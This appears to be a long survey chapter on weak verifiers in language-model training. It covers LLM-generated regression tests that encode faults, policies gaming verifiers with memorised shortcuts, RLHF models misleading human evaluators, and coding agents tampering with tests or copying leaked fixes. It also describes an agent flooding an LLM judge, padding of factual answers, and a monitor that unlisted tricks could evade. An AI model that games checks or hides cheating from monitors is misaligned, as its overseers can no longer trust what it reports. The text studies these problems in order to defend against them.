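When a new test fails, test-generation tools usually take the program to be correct and either revise the test until it passes or discard it. This is reasonable for regression tests, which record a program's current behavior so that developers notice later changes. But if the program has a fault, every remaining test either misses the fault or treats it as correct.

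Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied model-written tests in three large Python projects. They injected small faults, such as a reversed comparison, into 145 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that at least one model-written test could catch. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between them, and had it write a test for the changed lines. The model had up to six turns to make the test pass.

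A tool would normally discard any test that still failed, but the researchers kept some to see what that rule removes.

| Result on the faulty and the correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only on the faulty code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes only on the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

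The tests in the second row reveal the fault, and the usual rule would delete all of them. Of the tests the rule keeps, 11% to 29%, depending on the project, would fail once someone fixed the fault.

In one SciPy example, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call raised an error. The model generated a test asserting that this call should raise an error, accurately describing the fault but treating it as a requirement.

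The faults were artificial and the tests came from one small model, so the percentages may not carry over to other settings. Charoosaei and colleagues also note that many of the faults the tests revealed were obvious and unrealistic. But whatever the model, a judge that follows the rule, treating its own failing tests as mistakes and repairing them until they pass, is no longer testing the program.

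The same researchers cite an earlier paper, *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), which found that models detect fewer faults when they generate tests from faulty code. Five models wrote ten solutions to each task in three sets of Python problems. Konstantinou and colleagues kept solutions that gave wrong outputs without crashing and failed no more than half of the reference tests, then chose the one whose fault was hardest to detect for each task. The models' tests exposed 25% of these faults when written before any code existed, but only about 14% when written after the faulty code. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing first, did not help.

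So the original comparison is mainly about the order of work when one model writes both the program and the tests. A separate judge may be less affected because it doesn't have the policy's earlier reasoning in its context. It would still be affected if it read the program first, as the models in Zhao and colleagues' study were.

The 25% detection rate is also low. On faults like these, a judge with independent tests would accept 75% of the wrong programs, and one with tests based on the faulty code would accept 86%. In the earlier Bayes example, where half of the outputs are correct and 95% of correct ones pass, a pass would raise the probability of correctness from 0.50 to 0.56 with the independent tests and to 0.52 with the tests based on the faulty code. Writing tests before reading the code avoids one source of error, but it doesn't ensure that the tests can tell correct programs from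 wrong ones.

### Policies that learn to pass

The experiments on test generation measure how often faulty programs pass the tests before any model is trained against them. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), Helff, Delfosse and colleagues studied what happens when a model is trained against a verifier that is easy to satisfy in the wrong way.

Each task gives a model facts about some trains and their cars, such as each car's colour, and states which trains go east. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the directions, for example that a train goes east if it has a red car. The verifier applies the rule to the trains in the task and checks that it predicts their directions correctly. It doesn't compare the rule with a reference, because a correct rule can take many forms.

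Some models passed by listing the eastbound trains by name (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on) instead of finding a rule. The verifier accepts such a list because it gives the right direction for every train in the task. GPT-5 once wrote a less obvious version that had the form of a general rule but named particular cars instead of their properties.

To detect this, the researchers renamed every train and car, changed nothing else, and applied the model's original answer to the renamed trains. The rule about red cars still works because the colors haven't changed, but a list of the old names fails. An answer that passes on the original task and fails on the renamed one counts as a shortcut. The method needs only the model's final answer, so it also works on models whose reasoning is hidden.

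Each model attempted 1,000 tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the hardest 250, GPT-5-nano found a real rule in 3% of cases and used a shortcut in 184 (74%). The original verifier would have scored it at about 77%. GPT-5-mini used no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort, so it used part of the extra computation to find answers that only looked right. The full GPT-5 used four shortcuts.

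Helff and colleagues link the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards, because none of the models they classed as trained without such rewards used shortcuts. OpenAI has not disclosed how its models were trained, so their classification is an assumption. Some models trained with these rewards, including two sizes of OLMo-3, also used no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, used 13.

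A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence, though it included only one run with each verifier. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one against the original verifier and the other against a verifier that renames the trains. With the original verifier, scores on the original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. Scores on the original tasks then kept rising while scores on the renamed tasks levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a possible 10. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

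The original verifier applied the answers to the trains correctly, but it only tested cases the policy had already seen, so an answer that merely listed those cases would pass every test. Renaming catches answers that depend on names, but not other errors. Similarly, moving every date forward by a month would expose a date function that had memorized the judge's examples, but the function with the `<` mistake would handle the new dates exactly as it handled the old ones.

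A policy can also learn to pass tests it hasn't seen. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, then gave human evaluators a few minutes to decide whether each output was correct. On programming problems, the evaluators could run a program on tests of their own. Training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but not at solving the problems. The share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose by about 18 percentage points, and some of these programs passed every test the evaluator had written. The models were small by current standards, and the time limit favoured quick, confirmatory tests, but a tool-using judge with a limited number of calls faces a similar constraint.

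### Tampering and leaked answers

In the cases so far, the output is wrong and the checks are too weak to reveal it. An agent that works in a real file system can also pass by tampering with the tests, or with the program that runs them, so that the result no longer depends on its work. Or it can find the answer somewhere it wasn't supposed to look, such as the project's later history or the website where the developers published their fix.

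These failures need different remedies. Stronger tests can expose a wrong program, but they don't help if the agent can rewrite them. If the agent copies a correct fix, no test of the finished code can show that it didn't solve the problem itself. A judge has to examine what the agent did along the way to detect the copying.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers both weak tests and improper behaviour. The team trains coding agents on bug fixes from GitHub, using the tests that came with each original fix as the verifier. Some of these tests don't match the task. For example, they may check an unrelated feature or require a spelling mistake from the original developer's code. The oracle problem arises again here, since the expected answer is copied from a person's program.

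To filter out such tasks, the team built a judge that explores the project, runs commands and compares the tests with the instructions. Its agreement with human annotators was lower on whether the tests matched the task (an $F_1$ of at most 0.81) than on whether the instructions were clear (at least 0.91). Judging the match is harder and requires working out which behaviour the tests cover. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

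Improper behaviour was common. In one set of training runs, 60% of all attempts passed the tests. Attempts where the agent tampered with the expected results passed only 47% of the time, probably because the team had already secured the environment and because agents may resort to tampering when they are stuck. Attempts where the agent retrieved a copy of the solution passed 72% of the time. These made up only 4.3% of attempts, but training would tend to make them more common because they passed more often than average.

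The team therefore added a behaviour monitor, which examines the agent's commands, network access and edits for suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request. When it finds one, the training program reduces the agent's reward. A separate reviewing agent regularly looks through recent attempts for new tricks, and the team adds recurring ones to the patterns the monitor checks for.

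The table gives the averages over three versions of the SWE-bench software benchmark, with and without the monitor. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

| Share of all attempts | No monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without triggering it | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

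The total pass rate was lower with the monitor, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the policy that cheated. In the later stages of the unmonitored run, the pass rate could stay high while the share of clean passes fell sharply.

The introduction to *The Verification Horizon* credits these results to the quality judge and the monitor together, but the published comparison varies only the monitor. The monitor also determines what counts as cheating, so if the policy had learned a trick that wasn't on the list, it would have appeared as a clean pass. The fall from 28.57% to 0.56% is good evidence that the agents stopped using the listed tricks. The regular search for new tricks makes a wholesale switch to unlisted ones less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

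A clean pass also doesn't show that the tests were adequate. An honest but incorrect fix that passes an incomplete test suite counts as clean in the second row, and it contains nothing for the monitor to flag.

### Judges that run the finished work

Some work has no suitable test suite, so a judge has to inspect it. For web pages, the Qwen Team first used judges that saw the source code or screenshots and scored the page against a checklist. During reinforcement learning, the policy learned to write more and more code for styling and page behaviour, which raised its score. The judge was supposed to reward pages that worked well, but it seems to have found more signs of quality in longer code.

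The replacement judge tests a page by operating it. One model plans a complete series of clicks, key presses and form entries, a program carries them out in a real browser, and another model scores the recorded result. Training against this judge raised test scores, and the length of the policy's code stayed stable. In a separate experiment, the team generated four pages for each request and trained on those the judge selected, which raised a human evaluation score from 78 to 84. That result matters more than the judge's own scores because people did the evaluation.

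An interactive judge can still choose weak checks. The planning model sees the page before it decides what to click, so it could test the features the policy built and overlook one the policy left out. The checklist should reduce this risk if it comes from the user's request. The judge still receives the source code, although its score depends mainly on what happened in the browser.

Text that an agent passes to its tools can also influence a judge. In Gaia2, Meta's benchmark for AI assistants, the verifier includes a language model that checks the content of the agent's actions. During reinforcement learning, an agent learned to put complex strings into its tool calls, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong actions. As with the long web pages, the agent changed what the judge had to read instead of doing the task better.

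The broadest tasks in the Qwen Team's study involve building a complete software project from a written specification. The team evaluated these projects with an agent that turns the specification into a checklist, inspects the project and scores it. To test this agent, they had it score projects by several models on 104 tasks that also had a full set of tests. They then reviewed its failures and revised its instructions.

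At first, the evaluator often just read the code. When it wrote tests, they were often too few or too simple to expose real bugs, so plausible but incorrect code received good marks. After the team required it to run tests, it mostly checked individual functions and missed projects that wouldn't start. It also sometimes drew its evidence partly from the work it was supposed to check, by running tests the policy had left in the project, repairing the policy's code before scoring it, or dismissing a failing test because it judged the policy's behaviour acceptable.

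More precise instructions helped up to a point. The evaluator's first choice among up to four projects was the best one 58% of the time with the first revised instructions and 67% with the fourth, but 60% with a fifth version that had long lists of prohibited commands and further rules. Between the first and fourth versions, the average gap in score between the chosen project and the best available one barely changed, from 0.086 to 0.089, because the evaluator's remaining mistakes were larger.

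The team used the fourth version to select training examples, and these gave better results than the same number chosen at random. Selection is a milder test than reinforcement learning against the evaluator's scores, because a single round doesn't compound the evaluator's errors.

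## Web searches used to check factual claims

A judge usually checks factual writing by searching the web, and most such judges follow the same steps. A language model splits the text into atomic claims, each with one piece of information, and writes search queries for each claim. A search engine returns pages or short extracts, and a model labels the claim as supported or not. The score is the share of claims labeled as supported, known as factual precision.

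Min and colleagues set this pattern in 2023 with FActScore, which compared claims in biographies with Wikipedia. In 2024, Wei and colleagues extended it to other subjects and to web search with SAFE, and Song, Kim and Iyyer followed with VeriScore, which extracts only claims that a search could verify. SAFE also discards claims that are irrelevant to the question. VeriScore's designers objected that this step removed many verifiable claims, according to Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*

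The system that Fang and Mackenzie (2026) describe in *FactSearch* still uses this pattern. It writes two queries for each claim, sends them to five search engines and reports the share of claims it judged factual. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) also uses VeriScore as a training reward in one of its two reinforcement learning baselines.

### A false date for a real event

Suppose a policy writes that the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge near Edinburgh, opened in 1882. Construction began that year, but the bridge opened in March 1890.

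To check the claim that the Forth Bridge opened in 1882, a judge might search for "Forth Bridge opened 1882". This query favours pages that contain all of those words, and many histories of the bridge do, because they mention both the start of construction and the opening. Search results often show only an extract, such as "work on the Forth Bridge began in 1882". This mentions the right bridge and the claimed year, so a judge looking for support could accept it. If someone else has made the same mistake online, the query is also more likely to find their page.

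A neutral question, such as "When did the Forth Bridge open?", leaves out the year the policy claimed. Pages that answer it give 1890, which the judge can compare with the claim. Because the question doesn't depend on the year the policy wrote, the policy's mistake can't influence the search. Similarly, a test written from the task alone can't copy a mistake from the code.

The query that restates the claim is a confirmatory check if the judge only looks for matching text, because the search finds matching text whether the claim is right or wrong. The query can still expose the error if the judge opens a page and reads as far as the opening date. The outcome depends on both the query and how the judge reads the results.

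### Partial matches and omissions

Benchmarks for fact-checkers don't always penalize a judge for accepting partially supported claims. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) tested a search-based checker on four datasets. Two of them had a separate label for such claims, which *FIRE* merged into "true" to make the labels binary. Checkers can also be too strict. One rejected a claim about the "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" because the name in the evidence was "Word-Cross Puzzle".

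*Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained a checker to search, and aimed to stop it from answering "support" after verifying only one part of a claim. For a correct "support" or "refute" label, the checker earned the full reward only if it also cited all of the evidence listed in the dataset, and half the reward if it cited more than half of that evidence. This reduces the reward for partial matches, but it requires a dataset that already lists the evidence.

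The searches don't check for what a text leaves out. A biography of a politician could omit a criminal conviction and still have perfect precision. VeriScore measures recall as $\min(1, S/K)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $K$ is a target, usually the median number of claims in responses to the same dataset. But any supported claim counts towards the target, however unimportant. The target also depends on which models are compared, and Amatya and colleagues found that changing the models could shift the combined score for identical responses by more than 0.1.

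### When the search leans one way

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, tested how much a one-sided search changes the verdict on a claim. They used HerO, a fact-checking system in which a language model (here Llama 3.1 8B) writes imaginary fact-checking articles about the claim. HerO then searches a store of real documents for text that resembles those articles, so the model's assumptions can affect what the search finds.

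For each of 500 claims, the researchers had the model write articles that supported the claim, refuted it or gave both sides. One claim was that Sean Connery had written a letter to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. The supporting article cited a biography of Jobs, while the refuting one called the story a popular myth.

The overlap between two searches is the number of documents both found divided by the number at least one of them found. It was 0.42 for the supporting and refuting searches, and 0.56 for the refuting and balanced ones. If two searches return equally many documents, an overlap of 0.42 means that about 41% of each search's results are missing from the other's.

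The verdicts changed much less than the evidence did. With its ordinary prompt, the system labelled 142 claims as supported and 334 as refuted. The supporting articles moved a net 4% of all claims from refuted to supported, and the other two kinds of article changed each label's share by at most 0.8 percentage points. So a prompt to refute the claim changed the evidence but hardly affected the verdicts, whereas the falsification prompts in the 2-4-6 games had improved success.

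This suggests that a competent reader can often recover from a one-sided search, but there are reasons not to rely on it. Claims that moved in opposite directions could have cancelled out in the net figures. The model also refused to write some of the supporting articles, which affected 94 of the 500 claims (including one that 5G causes COVID-19) and weakened the push towards support. The document store drew on fact-checking sites, so even a search that leaned towards support could find a page rejecting the claim. Such a page is unlikely to exist for a wrong date that a policy has just made up.

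Fang and Mackenzie chose two queries per claim partly to reduce confirmation bias. With GPT-4, FactSearch labelled 91% of claims correctly, compared with 84% for an older system, FacTool. The two systems also used different search engines, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second query. Two queries that both contain "1882" would probably be little better than one.

### Choosing each query after reading the last result

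After reading each set of search results, FIRE, the checker that Xie and colleagues built, gives a verdict if the model is confident and writes another query if it isn't. SAFE also writes its queries one at a time, but it makes a fixed number of searches before considering a verdict. In the bridge example, a judge using FIRE's approach could notice that the first extract is about construction and search for the opening date, but it could also stop at the first extract.

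Xie and colleagues present FIRE mainly as a way to save money. With GPT-4o-mini, it cut model costs by a factor of 7.6 on average and search costs by a factor of 16.5 compared with other systems, with similar overall performance. Much of the saving came from judging claims without any search. On the BingCheck dataset, GPT-4o-mini reached most of its verdicts from memory.

For training, the share of false claims that a checker accepts matters more than its overall accuracy. With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE accepted 41% of the 56 false claims in FacTool-QA, and SAFE accepted 21%. FIRE accepted 52% when it could not search. With the stronger GPT-4o, FIRE accepted 29% and SAFE accepted 23%. Neither system was consistently better on two other datasets. A judge that relies on memory is especially risky in training if it shares the policy's misconceptions.

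On a fourth dataset, requiring FIRE to search at least once reduced the share of false claims it accepted from 26% to 22%. The requirement also made it reject more true claims and nearly doubled search costs, so Xie and colleagues kept the cheaper setting. That choice makes sense for a fact-checking service, but a developer training a policy might prefer the extra search.

Seeing earlier results didn't guarantee a better next query. The model tended to repeat itself even when instructed to seek new information, and another prompt to encourage variety didn't help. The researchers therefore ended the search when consecutive queries or results were nearly identical.

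### Four ways to raise an average

Suppose a biography contains 20 claims, 12 true and 8 false, and the judge labels all of them correctly. The biography's precision is 0.60. Each change in the table raises this score to 0.80.

| Change | Claims the judge accepts | Claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
| Correct four false claims | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Remove five false claims | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
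| Add 20 easy true claims | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Replace four false claims with false ones that the judge accepts | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Only the first change requires the policy to know more. Removing false claims makes the text safer, and often better, but a policy can go too far and leave out most of what the reader wanted. Adding easy claims is padding. After either of these two changes, the score still accurately measures how much of the text is true, but the last change makes the score wrong.

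Let $S$ be the number of accepted claims, $T$ the total and $a$ the probability that the judge would accept one more. Adding that claim raises the expected precision if

$$\frac{S + a}{T + 1} > \frac{S}{T}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad a > \frac{S}{T}$$

Adding a claim raises the score whenever the judge is more likely to accept it than the average claim already in the text. An obvious claim such as "She was a person" nearly always meets this condition. A doubtful date that the judge accepts half the time would raise the score of a biography with a precision of 0.35, but lower the score of one with a precision of 0.70.

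### Obvious and repeated claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* how much padding can raise these scores. They fine-tuned models to write biographies made up of obvious facts or of the same facts reworded. FActScore gave Mistral-7B's ordinary biographies a precision of 54%, its obvious ones 83% and its repetitive ones 78%. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, scored 82% with obvious facts. SAFE also rated Mistral's obvious and repetitive biographies well above its ordinary ones.

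In another test, the researchers took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false and added filler sentences from the fine-tuned models. With enough filler, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals.

Their remedy, Core, filters the claims before the judge checks them. It never keeps two claims if one implies the other, which removes repetition. Among the remaining possible selections, it chooses the one with the largest total weight. The weight of a claim $c$ is roughly

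$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid \text{obvious facts})$$

where the obvious facts are statements like "this person exists". A claim that is almost certain given those facts has a weight near zero, while a surprising one has a high weight. With Core, the FActScore precision of Mistral's ordinary biographies fell only to 50%, but that of the obvious ones fell to 36% and the repetitive ones to 22%. GPT-2's obvious biographies scored below 1%.

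Core wouldn't catch padding made of true, informative facts that are irrelevant to the question unless the developer also used its optional relevance filter. It would also give a surprising false date a high weight, so the judge would have to catch the error. Because the researchers used examples to teach the models to pad, the experiment doesn't show whether a policy would discover padding through reinforcement learning.

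### Training with precision as the reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that policies do learn to give correct facts that don't answer the question. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with a version of VeriScore fast enough to use during training. In an early experiment, they asked the model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed, but it omitted the work Wildes is best known for, defending John Lennon against deportation.

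The researchers therefore tested a reward with three terms:

$$R = \frac{S}{T + 1} + \lambda \log(1 + S) + \mu B$$

The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. As a check on relevance and general quality, $B$ is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer over a reference model's, and 0 otherwise. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer over the starting model's.

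| What the reward included | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

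The run that rewarded precision and detail had the highest precision and more supported claims per answer than the precision-only run, but the lowest win rate. The researchers found that its answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. The relevance term reversed most of this, although padding returned when detail had a high weight.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also report that rewarding factuality alone made answers much shorter, but in the table the number of supported claims rises even with the precision-only reward. The extra 1 in the denominator of the precision term may explain this. An answer with one correct claim and no errors earns 1/2, while one with 30 correct claims and no errors earns 30/31, so the term also favours longer answers. The number of supported claims did fall, from 23.5 to 17.5, when the researchers fine-tuned the model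 on its own most precise answers before reinforcement learning.

VeriScore ran on different models in training and in the final evaluation, which makes it less likely that the policy was exploiting one model's quirks. But the method was the same, and no human checked the results. If both versions accepted the same false claims, those claims would count as gains.

### Rewarding only answers with no contradiction

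Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, replaced the average with a binary reward. A verifier compares the whole response with retrieved passages, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. If each of $T$ claims independently has a probability $q$ of being contradicted, the expected reward is

$$(1 - q)^T$$

Adding easy true claims doesn't raise the reward, because they can't make up for a false one. Every doubtful claim lowers the expected reward. With $q$ at 5%, a response with 10 claims gets an average reward of 0.60, and one with 30 gets 0.21. The binary reward therefore removes the incentive to pad but creates a strong incentive to leave things out.

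Training Qwen3-8B with the binary reward reduced the share of incorrect claims in its long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, while a VeriScore reward reduced it to 40.6%. The two rewards differed more on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, where the score went from 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward and to 42.2 with VeriScore. The researchers observed that the VeriScore-trained model tended to write in vague, high-level terms.

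In biographies, the binary reward reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the policy stopped making were wrong. On a set of short factual questions, the policy learned to decline 55%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%.

These good results depended on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. When the penalty was too weak, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers. Two other versions of the reward caused different problems. When the reward was the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, the policy wrote true but less relevant statements. When it was a factuality rating from 0 to 10, the policy exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles.

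In this method, the researchers searched Google before training, using a reference answer for each prompt, and saved up to ten pages per prompt. The policy's wording can affect which passages the verifier reads from those pages, but not which pages are available. If the policy makes a false claim about something the pages don't mention, the verifier will find nothing that contradicts it. The policy doesn't seem to have gained much from this weakness, because the final evaluation counted a claim as correct only if evidence supported it, and the share of incorrect claims still fell.

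### Other rewards and a replication

Several other methods judge outputs against evidence. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a factual checklist prepared before training, scores general quality separately, and penalizes long or redundant answers. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) rewards a correct final answer and adds the average score of the reasoning steps. A step scores well if the evidence implies it.

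If the policy has access to the sources, the safest claim is a sentence copied from them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that policies exploit rewards for faithfulness to sources in this way, and that common defences only shift the exploitation elsewhere. The copied sentences may all be accurate without forming a useful answer.

Amatya and colleagues retrained five factuality methods, including the one from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. On a common benchmark, the methods produced almost no significant gains over the untrained model. The method with the highest precision on biographies had learned to give very short answers, which averaged 0.4 supported claims each.

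They also examined padding, which they call filler, in the form of true claims that don't address the prompt. Among the biographies written by their retrained version of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' model, those with more padding received higher rewards. But training doesn't seem to have made padding more common. A relevance filter removed an average of 1.1 supported claims from each of the trained model's biographies, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. The replication used only a tenth of the original number of training steps, so the policy had little time to improve or get worse. The falling win rate in the original experiments is stronger evidence that training increases padding, as it did in the access-gate experiments.

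### False claims that a search would support

In these experiments, policies learned to make safer claims and to pad their answers. None of the experiments shows a policy learning to write false claims that a search appears to support. Something similar has happened with code, though, where training produced more incorrect programs that human evaluators accepted.

A policy could learn to make errors that searches seem to confirm without any intent to deceive. If it doesn't know when the Forth Bridge opened, it might sometimes write 1882, the year construction began, and sometimes a random year. If the judge accepts 1882 more often because it appears in many pages about the bridge, training will favour it over the random years. The remaining errors would increasingly be near misses, such as the date of a related event or an award that went to a colleague. The policy wouldn't need to see the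 search results, because its rewards would depend on them.

However, the policy may earn more reward in other ways. With an averaged reward, including a near miss raises the score only if the judge accepts it more often than the rest of the text, which becomes harder as precision rises. With the binary reward, leaving the date out always scores at least as well, apart from the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The risk is probably greatest when the prompt asks for a specific fact and an answer without it would score badly on relevance.

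Amatya and colleagues provide some direct evidence on how often false claims pass. Two of them labelled 300 claims from the untrained model and the five trained ones. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Its errors were therefore mostly rejections of true claims, which is reassuring. But the sample was small, the training runs were short, and 97% is an average, so the error rate could be much higher for particular kinds of nearly true claims.

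When the researchers checked each biography against its subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. Many of the rest may be true but missing from Wikipedia, since VeriScore treats a true claim without evidence the same as a false one.

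A developer could look for near misses by sampling accepted claims before and after training and having people check them with neutral questions. If a larger share were false after training, the policy would be learning to write errors that the search supports. The developer couldn't detect this from precision alone, because precision rises in the same way when the policy learns the right date.

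## Checks built to refute, and checks the policy cannot predict

The experiments described so far mainly changed the judge's prompt to improve its checks, with mixed results. A developer can also change what the judge is rewarded for, stop it from choosing its own checks, or supplement it with other checks. Researchers have tested only some of these remedies by training a policy for hundreds of steps, and the judge did not choose its own searches or tests in any of those experiments.

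### Paying the judge for counterexamples

A counterexample is a specific input or fact that shows an output is wrong, such as the ranges 1–5 and 5–9 March for the date function. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge called Arbiter, trained to find counterexamples to programs written for programming competitions.

Arbiter receives a problem and a program, and can run its own tests in a sandbox. It then submits a verdict, a written diagnosis and, if it thinks the program is wrong, a short script that prints one input. It never sees the official tests or a reference solution, but the training system has both. The system uses the official tests to find the right verdict. It also checks that the judge's input obeys the problem's rules, then compares the program with the reference solution on that input.

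In a trial, the researchers rewarded the judge only for reaching the right verdict. About 85% of the 20,000 training programs were faulty, so a judge could do well by calling every program wrong. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Tool calls fell from 4.9 per run to below one. The judge had apparently learned to guess instead of testing. A training set of mostly correct programs would presumably encourage it to guess that programs are correct.

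For the final version, they made most of the reward for a rejection depend on proof:

| What the judge does with a faulty program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rejects it | 0.05 |
| Submits a script that runs | 0.05 |
| Produces an input that obeys the rules | 0.10 |
| Produces an input that breaks the program | 0.75 |
| Names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

Accepting a correct program earns the full 1.00. The next table compares Qwen3.6-35B-A3B without tools, with tools, and after training. USACO-Judge has 900 programs, a third of them correct. The hard part of UOJ-Bench has 1,046 faulty programs, each of which passed the standard tests before someone found an input that broke it.

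| | No tools | Tools | Tools and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs broken, all test sets | 16.10% | 40.61% | 62.67% |
| Correct verdicts, USACO-Judge | 65.11% | 71.41% | 87.41% |
| Faulty programs broken, UOJ-Bench hard | 10.85% | 31.47% | 50.66% |
| Faulty programs rejected, UOJ-Bench hard | 87.57% | 67.43% | 83.40% |

Stronger models may not need this training. GPT-5.5 broke 82% of the faulty programs without tools, though its output cost about 65 times as much per program, which would become expensive over a training run.

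### Why tools lowered the rejection rate

On the hard UOJ-Bench programs, tools nearly tripled the untrained model's success at finding counterexamples, but the model rejected fewer of the programs. The published results don't show why.

A test set with only faulty programs can't distinguish a careful judge from one that rejects almost everything. On the hard part of USACO-Judge, the model without tools accepted only 25% of the correct programs, so it may have been rejecting too readily. With tools, it accepted 61% of the correct programs, but it also accepted more of the faulty ones, up from about 13% to 21% (calculated from the published precision and recall). Perhaps a few passed tests made the model more willing to accept any program. Based on the same figures, about one in nine faulty programs got no verdict when the model had tools. Unfinished runs like these would also lower the rejection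 rate.

Training cut the share of faulty programs accepted on this set to about 7%, while the share of correct programs accepted rose slightly, to 67%.

### When the search finds nothing

One counterexample proves that a program is wrong, however many tests it has passed. One competition program had passed every official test. Arbiter compared it with a simple, slow solution on 2,000 small random inputs and found no wrong answers. It then found a loop whose running time grew with the square of the size of the largest group of identical items. When Arbiter put all 200,000 items into one group, the program exceeded the time limit.

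Deng and colleagues acknowledge that Arbiter can still guess "correct" without evidence. The reward split even encourages this after a failed search. Suppose the judge then puts the probability that the program is correct at $p$. Accepting earns $p$ on average, while rejecting with a legal input that breaks nothing earns about $0.20(1-p)$. Accepting therefore pays more whenever

$$p > 0.20(1 - p), \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{6}$$

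So a judge that has run out of ideas does better to accept a program even if it thinks the program is probably wrong.

The researchers tested a penalty of 0.5 for accepting a faulty program, which raises this threshold to about 0.41. On the hard USACO-Judge programs, precision (the share of accepted programs that were correct) rose from 77.78% to 80.98%. Recall (the share of correct programs that the judge accepted) fell from 76.67% to 62.86%. They left the penalty out of the final version because rejecting correct programs also does harm. A developer using the judge for rewards might choose differently, since training can spread the errors the judge accepts.

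Deng and colleagues trained the judge, Arbiter, but did not train a policy against it, using it instead to guide revisions and choose among finished programs. When a smaller model wrote 64 programs per problem, selection with Arbiter raised accuracy on one benchmark from 66% to 83%, close to the 86% that perfect selection would give. The model wrote these programs before Arbiter judged them, so it could not adapt them to Arbiter's blind spots.

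The method also works only if the counterexamples can be checked. For USACO-Judge, experienced programmers had to write a program for each of the 39 problems to check that inputs were legal. In factual work, a source saying the Forth Bridge opened in 1890 could be a counterexample to the claim that it opened in 1882, but a person or another model would have to confirm that the source contradicts the claim.

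### Random checks and fixed checks

Suppose a report contains 20 figures, five of them wrong, and the judge has time to check three. If it draws the three at random, the probability that it finds at least one error is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{15}{3}}{\binom{20}{3}} = 1 - \frac{455}{1140} \approx 0.60$$

If only one figure is wrong, the judge has a 3/20, or 15%, chance of catching it. But if the judge always checks the same three figures and the policy has learned to get those right, the judge finds no errors in either case.

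A 15% chance of catching the error in a report matters because training repeats the draw many times. A flawless report always passes, while a report with one error passes 85% of the time. In the earlier reweighting model with a step size of 0.1, the ratio of single-error reports to flawless ones halves every 46 updates, and the ratio of five-error reports to flawless ones halves every 12. With fixed checks that the policy has learned to pass, all three kinds of report earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the flawless ones.

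A language model that chooses its own checks doesn't choose them at random, even if its choices vary between runs. It might usually pick the headline number, the first figure in the report or anything that looks surprising. Suppose its three choices always fall among the same eight prominent figures. Its logs would look varied, but it would never find an error in the other twelve. Training would then favour reports with errors only in those twelve over reports with errors among the eight.

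Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, describe a similar problem in code, where tests that a model samples independently tend to cluster on the most common inputs. Telling the judge to vary its checks may not be enough, because it could still vary them within the same narrow set. It is safer to list the possible checks and have an ordinary program draw from the list.

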